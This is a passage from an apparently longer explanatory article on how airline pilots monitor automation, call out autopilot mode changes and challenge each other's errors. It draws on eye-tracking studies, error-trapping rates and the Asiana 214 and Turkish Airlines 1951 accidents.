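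A crash near Amsterdam in 2009 fits that description. As Mumaw and colleagues recount, a faulty radio altimeter made Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 behave unexpectedly on approach. While running the landing checklist, the pilots saw contradictory indications about the speedbrakes, the panels that help slow the aircraft. The cockpit recording showed that they were trying to make sense of these while the airspeed fell below its target. The aircraft became too slow to keep flying, and nine people died in the crash.

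The simulator results do not show that parallel monitoring causes pilots to miss errors, because Jarvis did not introduce any. The arrivals also demanded a lot of navigation, and the pilots may have been right to attend to it. With the autopilot on, each pilot spent only about a quarter of the time on the two displays combined, so the pilots could have been dividing up the other instruments without this showing in the totals for these two.

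The figures are totals over six minutes, so they also cannot show whether the pilots looked at the same thing at the same moment. Losing two captains leaves 15 complete crews, or 30 flights in each autopilot condition, yet the statistical test used 32 pairs of values, so at least some of the combined values seem not to come from two pilots on the same flight. This hardly affects the averages, but it is another reason not to treat them as a record of joint attention.

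### How shared attention weakens the second check

The cost of parallel attention depends on how far the pilots' misses coincide. Take again the hypothetical case in which each pilot misses 30 percent of errors. Let *p* be that miss rate, and let ρ be the correlation between the two pilots' misses. A correlation of 0 means that one pilot's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the same error, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same ones. The chance that both miss an error is then:

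P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

- If their misses are independent (ρ = 0), both miss 0.30² = 0.09, or 9 percent of errors.
- If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.195, or 19.5 percent.
- If the correlation is 1, both miss 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, and the second pilot adds nothing.

If each pilot misses 30 of every 100 errors, an independent second pilot would catch 21 of the 30 that the first misses. If the two pilots' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second would catch only 10.5. The correlation is the share of the second pilot's benefit that the crew loses. Jarvis recorded where pilots looked, not what they missed, so the experiment can't be used to estimate this correlation for real crews.

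Two pilots can miss the same problem for reasons other than where they look. If they have agreed on what to expect, both may see what they expect to see. They may also look at different displays that take their data from the same faulty sensor, so that neither display is an independent check on the other, however carefully the crew divides them. The FAA therefore treats considering that a display may be wrong, and continuing to look for other evidence, as part of effective monitoring.

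### Watching as if flying by hand

In both the 2017 circular and the 2022 guidance, the FAA advises pilots using the autopilot to monitor the instruments just as they would when flying manually. Britain's regulator gave the same advice in 2013. The advice is sound because pilots using an autopilot can fall into poor monitoring habits without noticing. A pilot who stops paying attention while flying by hand soon feels the aircraft wander, but an autopilot usually levels off at the right altitude whether or not anyone is watching.

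But Jarvis considers the advice unrealistic. People look at an instrument more when they expect it to show something new and when that information is valuable to them. With the autopilot on, the attitude display rarely shows anything that needs action, and pilots learn this unconsciously over thousands of hours of flying. To keep looking as often as before, they would have to consciously override the habit for the whole flight. In the simulator, the pilots flying would have had to look at the attitude display for more than four times as long as they did.

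Research on vigilance, the ability to keep attention on a task in which little happens, supports the same conclusion. Mumaw and colleagues cite experiments in which performance fell within as little as 15 minutes, even without interruptions. A US pilot's duty period can last up to 14 hours. In a 2015 study of missed callouts, Casner and Schooler found that pilots also let their minds wander. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that complete awareness throughout a duty period is impossible and that "exhortations to remain vigilant will not be effective". The FAA acknowledges in the 2017 circular that people have difficulty staying vigilant for long periods, yet it kept the advice in 2022.

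One could read the advice more loosely, as a reminder to stay mentally involved in the flight. The FAA also tells pilots to fly the aircraft mentally while the autopilot is on, which does not require any particular pattern of looking. If both pilots followed the advice literally, however, the gap in their monitoring could shift to the route. Jarvis's crews spent only about half as much time looking at the navigation display when they flew by hand as they did with the autopilot on.

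Planning by risk requires pilots to concentrate for short periods, which people are better able to do than concentrating throughout a flight. At a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, for example, the last 1,000 feet before leveling off take 40 seconds. Casner and Schooler suggested that pilots may be able to suppress mind-wandering when they anticipate a short, important period of monitoring. If so, it would be better to tell pilots when to concentrate than to tell them always to concentrate. Planning by risk helps less on a short, low flight, because most of the flight may count as highly vulnerable. It also leaves pilots least attentive during cruise, when rare failures can still occur.

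### Dividing what each pilot watches

If pilots tend to watch the same instruments, an airline could ask them to concentrate on different ones. Mumaw and colleagues think crews should ideally take a more complementary approach, and Jarvis calls for research on how to achieve this.

A second hypothetical example shows the possible gain. Suppose that half of all errors appear on the attitude display and half on the navigation display. Each pilot misses 10 percent of the errors on the display they concentrate on and 50 percent of those on the other, so each again misses 30 percent overall. For any one display, the two pilots' misses are independent.

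If both pilots concentrate on the navigation display, they jointly miss 1 percent of the errors there (0.10 × 0.10) but 25 percent of those on the attitude display (0.50 × 0.50), an average of 13 percent. If they concentrate on one display each, they jointly miss 5 percent on both (0.10 × 0.50). The crew then misses fewer than half as many errors, although neither pilot is more attentive. The 5 percent is also lower than the 9 percent for independent misses, because each pilot catches the most errors on the display where the other misses the most.

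The arithmetic leaves out several difficulties with dividing the instruments between pilots. The pilot monitoring may have to take control within seconds, and cannot do so safely without knowing the aircraft's attitude and speed. Some errors, such as a normal-looking descent that will not meet an altitude limit at the next point on the route, appear only when a pilot compares instruments. A pilot may also stop checking an instrument once it is assigned to someone else. However, assigning instruments makes clear who should have noticed a problem. In the 2018 experiments on shared monitoring, people who expected individual feedback did not reduce their checking.

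For these reasons, giving each pilot a different set of displays to check more often seems more promising than strictly dividing the instruments between them. Both pilots would still follow the flight path, and both would watch closely during turns, level-offs and the final approach, when there is little time to correct an error. The difference in emphasis would apply in steadier phases. Nobody has shown that airline crews would keep to this arrangement or catch more errors with it, so an airline would do well to test it in a simulator first, with staged errors on each display.

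The pilot flying should probably be assigned the attitude display and airspeed, because the pilot monitoring is more likely to be called away by the radio or the cabin and would then watch their own instruments less closely. An unnoticed loss of speed near the ground usually leaves less time for recovery than a missed turn on the route. With the displays divided this way, when the pilot monitoring announces "head-down", the pilot flying would also know which ones to take over.

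## Calling out and verifying automation mode changes

Airlines use callouts because assigning each pilot displays to watch does not ensure that either pilot looks when a flight mode changes. One pilot reads the new mode aloud from the mode annunciator, and the other checks it. Callouts are meant to prevent mode confusion, which *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes as a crew believing that the automation is in a different mode from the actual one, and therefore giving it the wrong commands or responding to it wrongly.

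### One mode change, step by step

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 10,000 feet with the autopilot on, and a controller clears it to descend to 6,000. The pilot flying turns a knob on the mode control panel, where pilots select modes and targets, until a window shows 6,000. The pilot then selects vertical speed mode and sets a descent of 1,500 feet per minute.

The panel shows what the pilot has asked for, but not whether the automation is doing it. The button may not have registered, or the pilot may have pressed the one beside it. So the pilot reads the result aloud from the annunciator, for example "vertical speed, altitude armed". The pilot monitoring looks at the annunciator on their own side of the cockpit and replies "checked" or points out what is wrong.

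Both pilots then watch the aircraft. In this mode the nose should drop and the rate of descent should settle at 1,500 feet per minute. If the aircraft stays level, either the mode is not the one they called or something else has failed. This last step checks the annunciator against a separate source of information, which a second reading of the annunciator would not provide.

Vertical speed mode is active, and altitude mode is armed to take over when the aircraft nears the selected altitude. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft takes about two minutes and 40 seconds to descend the 4,000 feet to its target of 6,000. If the pilot had dialed 5,000 instead of 6,000, the annunciator would show the same two modes, and the descent would look normal until the aircraft passed through 6,000. A callout is therefore more useful if it includes the target as well as the mode. The FAA warns in its 2017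 circular that such errors can stay hidden for some time.

An armed mode may also never become active. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes a crew that selected a mode to make the autopilot follow the track from the navigation system. The autopilot would switch to that mode only within 7.5 nautical miles of the track. The aircraft never got that close and kept flying a heading, and the crew probably never realized that the switch had not happened. A callout when the crew selected the mode would have been correct if it described the mode as armed. The crew then needed to watch for the mode to become active, so that they could make a second callout if it did and notice if it didn't.

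A briefing note from the Flight Safety Foundation lists three questions a pilot should always be able to answer: what the pilot told the aircraft to do, whether the aircraft is doing it, and what the pilot planned for it to do next. The pilot can answer the first from the active mode and its target and the second from the aircraft's behavior, and the armed modes help with the third.

### Two named routines

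The FAA gives two examples of routines that airlines have built from these steps. In "Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene" (CAMI), a pilot confirms a proposed input with the other pilot and then activates it. Both pilots monitor the result and intervene if it is not what they wanted. In "Verbalize, Verify, Monitor" (VVM), a pilot says the change aloud, verifies it on the display and monitors what the aircraft does.

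Under CAMI, the second pilot checks a change before the automation acts on it. This suits changes to the programmed route, such as a new waypoint, because the crew can first compare them with the clearance. But CAMI's first two steps do not apply when the automation changes mode by itself, since no pilot has anything to confirm or activate. VVM works for both kinds of change, although it does not require the other pilot to agree before a selection takes effect.

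VVM could mislead a pilot who takes its wording as a strict order of events. A pilot who presses a button and immediately says "vertical speed" has usefully told the other pilot what they intend, but has not yet read the annunciator. If they then glance at the display, what they just said may shape what they see. Pilots can avoid this by using different words for the two steps, such as "selecting vertical speed" before they look and "vertical speed" after.

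Whichever routine an airline chooses, the FAA wants both pilots to understand the active mode and its effects, and to respond so that the aircraft maintains its intended path and energy. The circular gives no figures on how many errors either routine catches.

### Which changes to call, and who speaks first

The FAA lets each airline decide when to require a spoken callout, and asks it to consider the crew's workload, their other tasks and unanticipated mode changes. Some airlines require no callouts. One was Turkish Airlines, whose Flight 1951 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009. According to Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the Dutch Safety Board, the airline followed Boeing's guidance and required its crews only to "check" the modes, which they could do silently.

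When one pilot checks a mode change silently, the other cannot tell whether the check has happened. If a callout is required, silence is a sign that something is missing. However, callouts take time away from other conversation. In an eye-tracking study that Dekker coauthored, crews encountered 512 mode changes in 12 flights of about an hour each, or roughly 43 per flight. If a callout and its reply together take four seconds, calling out every change would occupy about three minutes of each hour.

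Three minutes an hour is not much, but mode changes come in clusters. Flight 1951 had eight between 4,000 feet and the end of the flight, while its crew was also extending the flaps, talking to controllers and running a checklist. Crews may also start making frequent callouts without thinking. In Skitka's experiment with students, a constant "Verify" prompt had no measurable effect.

Requiring callouts only for unexpected changes would remove most of the talk but also most of the benefit, because pilots who believed everything was normal would have no prompt to look at the annunciator. Airlines may do better to save time by reserving callouts for changes in what controls speed and height, especially near the ground, and letting crews check the rest silently. The FAA also suggests writing the expected mode changes into the script for each maneuver and, where possible, matching existing callouts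 to them. Pilots would then know when to look and would more easily notice if an expected change did not happen.

If the pilot who made the selection speaks first, the other pilot knows what the annunciator should show before looking at it, and may see what they expect. If the other pilot reads the annunciator first, the two readings are closer to independent, but that pilot may be busy on the radio. A pilot can also reply "checked" without looking. An airline could require the reply to include something the first pilot left out, such as the armed mode or the target altitude, which the second pilot would normally have to read from the display.

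When the automation changes mode by itself, neither pilot is alerted by the other's hand movement. If whoever notices first is supposed to speak, each pilot may leave it to the other, as partners did in the 2018 experiments on shared monitoring. An airline could avoid this by making the pilot flying responsible for the callout and having the pilot monitoring speak up if it does not come within a few seconds, though either rule works only if one of them is looking at the mode display.

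### Where pilots look when the mode changes

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots often failed to verify the modes they had selected, and often failed to notice changes the automation made by itself. Dekker reports figures from a 2001 paper by the same three researchers, apparently on the same simulator sessions. They counted how often pilots had looked at the annunciator during the change, and how often they had looked by about 20 seconds after it, which was ten seconds after the box around the new mode disappeared.

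| Kind of mode change | Pilot did not look during the change | Pilot still had not looked after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the pilot | 53% | 32% |
| Automatic and expected | 45% | 29% |
| Automatic and unexpected | 62% | 40% |

Pilots were least likely to look at unexpected changes, which are the most likely to cause mode confusion. This suggests that pilots look more because they expect a change than because the box attracts their attention. They also failed to look at about half of the changes they had selected themselves, although they knew exactly when those would happen. A callout rule should be easiest to follow for changes that pilots select themselves.

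The study by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eye movements of both members of each crew. The airline's procedure required a pilot to look at the annunciator first and then make the callout. Dekker reports that crews followed this procedure for 29 of the 512 mode changes, or 6 percent. Sometimes they looked without making the callout or made it without looking. They did not look at the annunciator at all for 40 percent of the changes.

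Crews looked at the annunciator for about 307 changes but completed the procedure for fewer than one in ten of those, so failing to look explains only part of the low compliance. The annunciator prompted only 4 percent of the callouts the crews made, and a quarter of those did not use the official wording. The crews seemed to rely more on the mode control panel, where they made their selections, even though manufacturers warn against this.

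Dekker's wording implies that neither pilot looked at 40 percent of the changes, which is high for two people. In the 747 study, pilots had still not looked at 29 to 40 percent of the changes after 20 seconds. If two such pilots looked independently, both would miss only about 8 to 16 percent. Dekker's higher figure would therefore mean that the second pilot added little, which fits the parallel attention that Jarvis found. But Dekker's figure and the 747 figures come from different crews and different ways of counting looks, so the comparison is rough.

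Neither figure measures the harm done when pilots did not look at the annunciator. A pilot who selects a mode and then sees the aircraft start to descend has some evidence that the selection worked, even without reading the annunciator. Dekker argues that crews generally judge the automation by what the aircraft does. The 483 departures from procedure in Björklund's study therefore show that crews did not always perform the check the airline required, but they should not be counted as 483 cases of mode confusion.

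### Looking without understanding

In one part of the 2007 experiment, the researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT, a submode of the autopilot's vertical navigation system that would keep it level instead of letting it start its descent. In VNAV PTH, a submode whose label differs only in its last three letters, the aircraft leaves cruising altitude at the planned point and follows a computed path down.

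Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in VNAV PTH before the descent point. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

A rule requiring pilots to look at the label might have raised the number who corrected the mode from four to about six, leaving about 14 with an aircraft that would not descend. This rough estimate assumes that all four successful pilots saw the label, which would mean that 13 pilots looked at it and 31 percent of them corrected the mode. It also assumes that the remaining seven would have done equally well if they had looked.

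Calling out a mode change might work better than just looking at the display, because a pilot has to read the letters to say "VNAV ALT" aloud, and the other pilot might recognize the problem. But a pilot can read out a label without knowing what it implies. Mumaw and Billman separate the steps between display and response: a pilot has to look, become aware of what the display shows, understand it, work out what will follow, and act. A callout is evidence that the pilot is aware of what the display shows, but it doesn't test the later steps.

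Knowing the consequences of every mode is hard. According to Aviation Today, researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado found 289 rules governing the transitions between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. Pilot training material covered fewer than half of them. Many annunciations looked alike but could lead to very different flight paths. If training leaves out a rule, two pilots with the same training may misread an annunciation in the same way, and their callouts will agree.

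### When crews are too busy to speak

Crews tend to drop mode callouts when they are busiest. Dekker summarizes a study of 19 flights (Goteman and Dekker, 2007) in which crews omitted an average of four to five mode callouts per flight, or 15 percent. When expert observers rated the workload as high, crews failed to call out 21 of 40 mode changes, or 53 percent, and did not make the missing callouts later. In Björklund's study, only one copilot made any mode callout during the missed approach, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away.

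The crews in Goteman and Dekker's study kept talking to air traffic control as usual during these periods. Dekker concludes that pilots may regard mode callouts as secondary and other coordination between people as central to the flight. Controllers also repeat unanswered calls, while a mode annunciator makes no sound.

A rule to call out every change is therefore less reliable than it looks, because crews comply least during approaches and other busy periods, when they have the least time to recover from an unnoticed mode. Stricter enforcement might increase the number of callouts, but pilots would have to take the time from other tasks. An airline could instead decide in advance which callouts crews may drop. The crews in the study already favored some callouts over others, perhaps unintentionally. They omitted 17 percent of callouts about vertical modes and 19 percent about lateral modes,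 but only 6 percent about the autothrottle.

Reducing the number of mode changes in the busy period also leaves more time for callouts. If a crew is high on approach, for example, a longer route from the controller can spare them from making several quick mode selections to descend.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco International Airport. Three of its 291 passengers died, and 49 people were seriously injured. The official account is the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). An instructor, who was the pilot monitoring, was supervising the pilot flying, and a third pilot was observing.

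The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying needed to descend faster. He selected flight level change speed (FLCH SPD), a mode in which the aircraft climbs or descends toward the altitude set on the mode control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. The sequence below combines the NTSB summary, the NTSB investigators' slide set *Operational Factors*, and *Asiana 214* from the trade publication AIN.

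| What the pilot flying did | What happened | What the crew said |
|---|---|---|
| Selected FLCH SPD | The autopilot began a climb | The pilot flying did not call out the mode change |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle changed to HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed | None of the three pilots noted the change |
| Lowered the nose to descend faster | At 500 feet, the rate of descent rose above 1,000 feet per minute | The instructor left out the callout due at that height |
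| Continued the approach | The rate of descent reached 1,500 feet per minute | The instructor said only "sink rate" |

The first missing callout concerned FLCH SPD. The pilot monitoring, an instructor, was busy with the flaps, which he moved to their landing setting just after the pilot flying selected the mode. If he had heard the annunciator read aloud, he would have known that the autopilot was now heading for the selected altitude. The pilot flying noticed the climb anyway and stopped it within moments, but the instructor missed a chance to see how the problem had begun and perhaps to suggest a safer remedy than idle thrust.

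HOLD was the more dangerous change. No pilot selected it directly; it resulted from pulling back the thrust levers in FLCH SPD. Once it was active, only the pilots could keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The pilot flying wanted idle thrust at that moment, so the aircraft's behavior gave no sign of trouble. Only the annunciator could have shown the crew the problem before the speed fell too far.

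A callout of "hold" would have come before the aircraft reached 500 feet. Even at 1,500 feet per minute, the highest descent rate in AIN's account, the crew would have had at least 20 seconds from 500 feet to push the thrust levers forward or abandon the landing. The callout could therefore have helped if one of the three pilots had known what HOLD implied and acted on it.

The accident report gives reason to doubt that they did. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, two of the five contributing factors the NTSB listed concerned the automation. The first was that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training did not adequately describe the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot, which made mode errors more likely. The second was the crew's nonstandard communication and coordination about using these systems. A callout rule addresses only the second factor. If none of the pilots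 understood that HOLD left the airspeed uncontrolled, they could have made and acknowledged a perfect callout and still let the aircraft slow down.

AIN describes another gap of this kind. Pilots could make the autothrottle control airspeed again by switching off both flight directors, which display guidance for the pilot to follow, but the crew never had both off at once. Cycling the flight directors was only an informal procedure at Asiana, and Boeing's manuals and training did not present it as a way to clear an autothrottle setting. A crew that relies on an informal procedure has even more reason to read the annunciator afterward to see whether the reset worked.

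The investigators also treated the other pilots' failure to detect the pilot flying's error as a separate problem. Bramble of the NTSB called it important for understanding the report's causal logic, according to a Flight Safety Foundation account. The instructor's "sink rate" callout came late and referred to the descent, not the missing thrust. The pilot flying made no callouts, so another pilot had to read the annunciator independently to detect the error.

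### A label with two meanings

On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the annunciator could have misled even a crew that read it aloud correctly. Controllers had turned the aircraft toward the runway late, leaving it above the normal descent path, so the crew selected vertical speed mode to get down to that path. The autothrottle should then have shown "MCP SPD", meaning it was holding the speed set on the mode control panel. Instead, it showed "RETARD" and moved the thrust levers to idle.

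The Boeing 737 had two modes with that label. One was for descents and normally gave way to a mode in which the autothrottle protected the aircraft from getting too slow. The other was for the last moments of an automatic landing and kept the thrust at idle without that protection. The aircraft had entered the landing mode because a faulty radio altimeter gave its height as minus 7 feet. Dekker notes that the autothrottle's part of the annunciator gave the crew no way to tell the two modes apart.

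Dekker thinks the pilots were probably too busy adjusting the descent to see the word "retard" appear. If one of them had called it out, it would have matched what both wanted, which was to slow down and descend. The callout could have exposed the fault only if one of them knew that vertical speed mode should have produced "MCP SPD". Dekker thinks the first officer, who was on his 17th flight in a 737, was unlikely to know this. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the type and might have known it, but the manuals available to him did not explain that the autothrottle took its height from the faulty altimeter whichever autopilot was on.

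Watching the aircraft did not help at first either. Its speed fell for 100 seconds, and the crew expected this for the first 70. In the last 30, the speed should have stopped falling and the autothrottle should have changed mode, but neither happened. Dekker cites research showing that people have great difficulty noticing when something fails to occur. Routines that begin with a mode change have the same weakness, because the sign of trouble here was that the mode did not change.

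Crews could counter this by saying in advance what should happen next. For example, on selecting idle thrust, the pilot flying might say, "Thrust should come up at landing speed." Both pilots would then know at what speed to check the thrust levers. The Flight Safety Foundation's third item, what the pilot planned for the aircraft to do next, covers armed modes, and this callout would extend it to the end of the current mode. The suggestion is untested, and a busy crew might skip this callout as readily as any other.

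Changing the equipment would depend less on the crew. Separate labels for the two modes would have made a callout more informative, and an autothrottle that compared both altimeters might have rejected the false height. In Dekker's reading, Boeing advised pilots after the accident to distrust the machine and watch it more closely. He criticizes this advice because it left in place a design that let a single sensor failure idle the engines.

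### Pointing and calling

Japanese railway workers use a related routine, pointing and calling. A train driver approaching a signal points at it and says aloud what it shows. The gesture directs the driver's eyes to the signal, and the words require the driver to identify it before acting. Some airlines use a version for two people. Typically, one pilot dials in a new altitude, and both point at the altitude window and say the number. The FAA mentions this "double-pointing" among the procedures airlines should train pilots to use.

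In 1994, Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested pointing and calling in a laboratory task that involved pressing buttons. People pressed the wrong button 2.38 percent of the time when they did neither, 1.54 percent when they only pointed, 1.0 percent when they only called, and 0.38 percent when they did both. Doing both thus reduced errors by about 84 percent, or two in every 100 presses.

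These were slips in the participants' own actions. The correct response was available each time, and a person who paid closer attention to it was more likely to press the right button. But when automation fails, the display a pilot points at may be wrong. A pilot who points at a false fire message and says "engine fire" has read the message correctly but is no closer to discovering that no engine is burning. The same limit applied when the NASA crews checked that they had the right engine.

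The railway task also gave people a definite moment to point, just before they pressed a button. A pilot dialing in an altitude has a similar moment, so double-pointing could plausibly catch an error such as entering 5,000 instead of 6,000. But when an autothrottle changes to HOLD by itself, no pilot action prompts the check. To detect the change, a pilot has to look at the annunciator without having just used the panel, and know what HOLD means.

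To find out whether pointing and calling helps crews catch machine errors, researchers would have to stage the errors. They could give two groups of crews the same false messages and unannounced mode changes, and have only one group point and call. That group would need to point at a second, independent indication before acting, a cross-check that could expose the error, because pointing at the message itself would mainly test whether they had read it.

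## Challenging an error and taking over

A callout can alert both pilots that the automation is in the wrong mode, but the aircraft will keep following that mode until one of them acts. Normally the pilot flying should act, because two people moving the controls at once can create a new problem. The pilot monitoring therefore has to get the pilot flying to make the correction, and know when to stop asking and take over.

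### From a deviation to a takeover

In its 2017 circular, the FAA asks airlines to decide in advance how large a deviation calls for a challenge, what the challenger should say, and when to take control. Its example is an aircraft that has drifted above the glidepath, the descent path to the runway marked by a radio beam. The cockpit display shows the drift in dots.

1. The pilot monitoring says "1-dot high".
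2. The pilot flying answers "correcting" and promptly brings the aircraft back to the glidepath.
3. If the pilot flying does not respond, the pilot monitoring challenges again.
4. If the second challenge also fails and safety requires it, the pilot monitoring says "I have control, going around", takes the controls, breaks off the landing and climbs away.

The circular is ambiguous about what counts as a failed challenge. In its example the pilot flying does not respond, but its general advice also mentions taking over when two challenges don't lead the pilot to correct the flight path. A pilot who twice answers "yes, I know" and stays high has responded without correcting anything. An airline would do better to base its rule on whether the pilot corrects the path, because the danger comes from the path.

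Many airlines have a version of this two-challenge rule, also called the two-communication rule. It is meant partly to reveal subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot looks normal but no longer takes in what is happening. Pilots do not always take over even when a colleague's incapacitation is obvious. In a 1970s simulator study, captains pretended to lose consciousness during a landing, and nearly a quarter of the first officers failed to take the controls. The Flight Safety Foundation (1988) stressed that crews should rarely need the second communication, since the first is meant to get an immediate response. It also asked what happens if both pilots wrestle for control. The fixed takeover words are meant to prevent this by making clear who is flying.

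If the pilot monitoring makes two challenges and waits five seconds after each, an aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute loses about 117 feet before the takeover, and one descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 250 feet. The first challenge therefore has to come early, and a pilot close to the ground has to be free to skip the second.

The pilot flying can also challenge the pilot monitoring, for example over a mode selection while flying by hand. The FAA's example for a missed selection is "approach mode still isn't armed – arm approach, please", which names the error and the correction.

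### Graded assertiveness

Pilots can object in stronger or weaker terms, and many hesitate to begin with the strongest. Graded assertiveness gives them a ladder to climb. One version, PACE, stands for probing, alerting, challenging and emergency warning. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002* illustrates it with an aircraft that is sinking below the glidepath:

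- **Probing:** The first officer asks whether the captain's display also shows the aircraft low.
- **Alerting:** The first officer states the deviation, such as one dot below the glidepath.
- **Challenging:** The first officer names the consequence and the remedy: "We are at risk of crashing. We have to go around."
- **Emergency:** The first officer says "I have control" and starts the go-around.

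A pilot can start at any step. Probing is suitable when there is time and the first officer may be the one who is mistaken. It is a poor choice just above the ground, because the captain may take the question as a request for information.

Fixed words spare the pilot from composing a sentence under pressure. The Canadian investigators asked Boeing 737 pilots at First Air how they would tell a colleague that an approach was unstable and that they needed to go around. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is not at the right speed, on the right path and set up for landing by a certain height. The airline had a policy on unstable approaches but no prescribed wording, and some pilots took up to 90 seconds to answer.

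With a fixed threshold, the pilot doesn't have to decide whether a deviation is worth mentioning. The threshold also makes the challenge less personal, because the first officer is applying the airline's limit rather than judging the captain. But it works only if crews take it seriously. If captains routinely continue past the limit and land without trouble, a first officer who enforces it will seem pedantic.

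### How often crews catch errors

In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) measured how often crews catch one another's departures from procedure on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation he could see, however small. He counted 899 deviations, about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 were in using checklists, 391 in monitoring, and 314 in the primary work of operating the aircraft.

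Someone trapped or at least discussed 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18 percent. That slightly overstates the crews' performance, because air traffic controllers caught 17 of the 161 and Berman caught 11, as a cockpit observer has to speak up about a serious safety problem. The two pilots caught 129, including some of their own. A pilot caught a colleague's deviation only about 100 times, or 11 percent of the total.

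| Kind of deviation | Observed | Trapped | Share trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the mode control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Aircraft systems set incorrectly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Use of the flight management computer | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Not monitoring the aircraft's state or position | 67 | 9 | 13% |
| Callout late or omitted | 211 | 12 | 6% |
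| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 | 1% |
| Continuing an unstable approach | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All deviations, including other kinds | 899 | 161 | 18% |

Crews caught about half of the mistakes in operating the automation (30 of 58 on the panel and the computer), but almost none of the omitted checks. A wrong altitude stays visible in a window, and a controller may query it, but nothing shows that a check was omitted, so a colleague has to remember that it was due. Any system of cross-checks has this weakness, because crews can stop performing them without either pilot noticing.

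In a sample of 31 flights, 89 percent of these deviations had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. For example, more than half of the late or omitted callouts were the one due 1,000 feet before leveling off, and the autopilot leveled off correctly anyway. However, 44 deviations, or 1.4 per flight, led to an undesired state such as a wrong speed or a wrongly set system. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1 percent of opportunities, since one airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, each of which a pilot could get wrong in several ways.

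The unstable approaches are more worrying. The 60 flights included 11, and in eight of them the crew continued below the height at which the airline required a go-around. All eight became stable before landing, one of them only at 200 feet. Five were stable by 500 feet, which led the researchers to ask whether a limit of 1,000 feet was realistic. No monitoring pilot called out the size of a deviation, such as "twenty knots fast", but the airlines did not require this.

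Monitoring captains trapped 27.9 percent of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers trapped 12.1 percent of the flying captain's. If both ranks noticed deviations equally often, first officers spoke up less than half as often as captains did. But Berman could not tell whether a silent pilot had missed the deviation or ignored it. The comparison also pools all kinds of deviation, so part of the gap could come from captains and first officers making different mistakes.

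Even if first officers corrected the flying pilot's deviations as often as captains did, 72 percent would still go uncorrected.

### Why the published rates differ

Dismukes and Berman compare their 18 percent with two higher figures. Klinect and colleagues reported in 1999 that crews trapped 36 percent of errors in line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride along on normal flights. Thomas and Petrilli reported in 2006 that crews in a simulator detected and actively managed 63 percent.

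Observers in the three studies counted different things. Klinect's observers recorded an average of 1.84 errors per flight, whereas Berman recorded 15 deviations. Klinect's crews trapped 36 percent of their errors, or about 0.7 per flight. Berman's crews trapped about 2.7 per flight, four times as many, but half the percentage. An observer who writes down every late callout adds many deviations that nobody will bother to correct. When Dismukes and Berman looked only at primary procedures, the rate was 35 percent, almost the same as in the audits.

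According to Sumwalt and colleagues, crews failed to detect 64 percent of the unintentional errors in an archive of more than 2,000 audited flights. That agrees with the 36 percent, but the two figures may include some of the same flights.

The simulator figure is harder to compare because simulations do not fully reproduce the pressures of airline work, and pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong. None of the three figures is the true trapping rate for airline crews. Crews seem to let most recorded errors pass on normal flights and to be much better at catching visible errors.

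### Why pilots stay silent

Orasanu, Fischer and colleagues asked pilots in two simulator studies, summarized by Dismukes and Berman, why they had not challenged an error. Both captains and first officers most often said they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to correct. The next most common reason was that they had not noticed it. Pilots challenged high-risk errors more often than low-risk ones, so their silence may often be sensible.

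A pilot often cannot tell at the time whether an error will matter. For example, a missed callout is harmless if the autopilot levels off but serious if someone has set the wrong altitude, and the crew makes the callout because it does not know which is the case.

Pilots also worry about nagging. Berman's flights lasted two hours on average, so a crew that challenged every deviation would have exchanged a correction about every eight minutes. A first officer may fear making the cockpit tense, and a captain may fear micromanaging. In other cases, the chance to challenge an error passes too quickly. The pilot flying cannot be sure that a colleague has forgotten the 1,000-foot callout until the altitude alert chimes, and by then there seems little point in mentioning it.

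Rank affects both whether pilots object and how. In the simulator studies, captains tended to give commands and first officers to hint, and first officers were less likely to raise an error that would embarrass the captain. The Civil Aviation Safety Authority's *Safety behaviours* (2019), an Australian training booklet, calls this difference in power an authority gradient. A steep gradient silences the junior pilot, but when the gradient is flat, two pilots of equal standing may also be slow to correct each other for fear of giving offense.

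The booklet's example of a steep gradient is a cargo flight that crashed at Lubbock, Texas, in January 2009. The first officer was flying the approach when the flaps malfunctioned, and the captain began troubleshooting without discussing a plan. The stall warning activated several times, and the airline's procedures called for a go-around when that happened. The first officer asked the captain whether she should go around, and he told her not to. The aircraft hit the ground short of the runway, and both pilots survived. The first officer later told investigators that she had trusted the captain to have a good reason.

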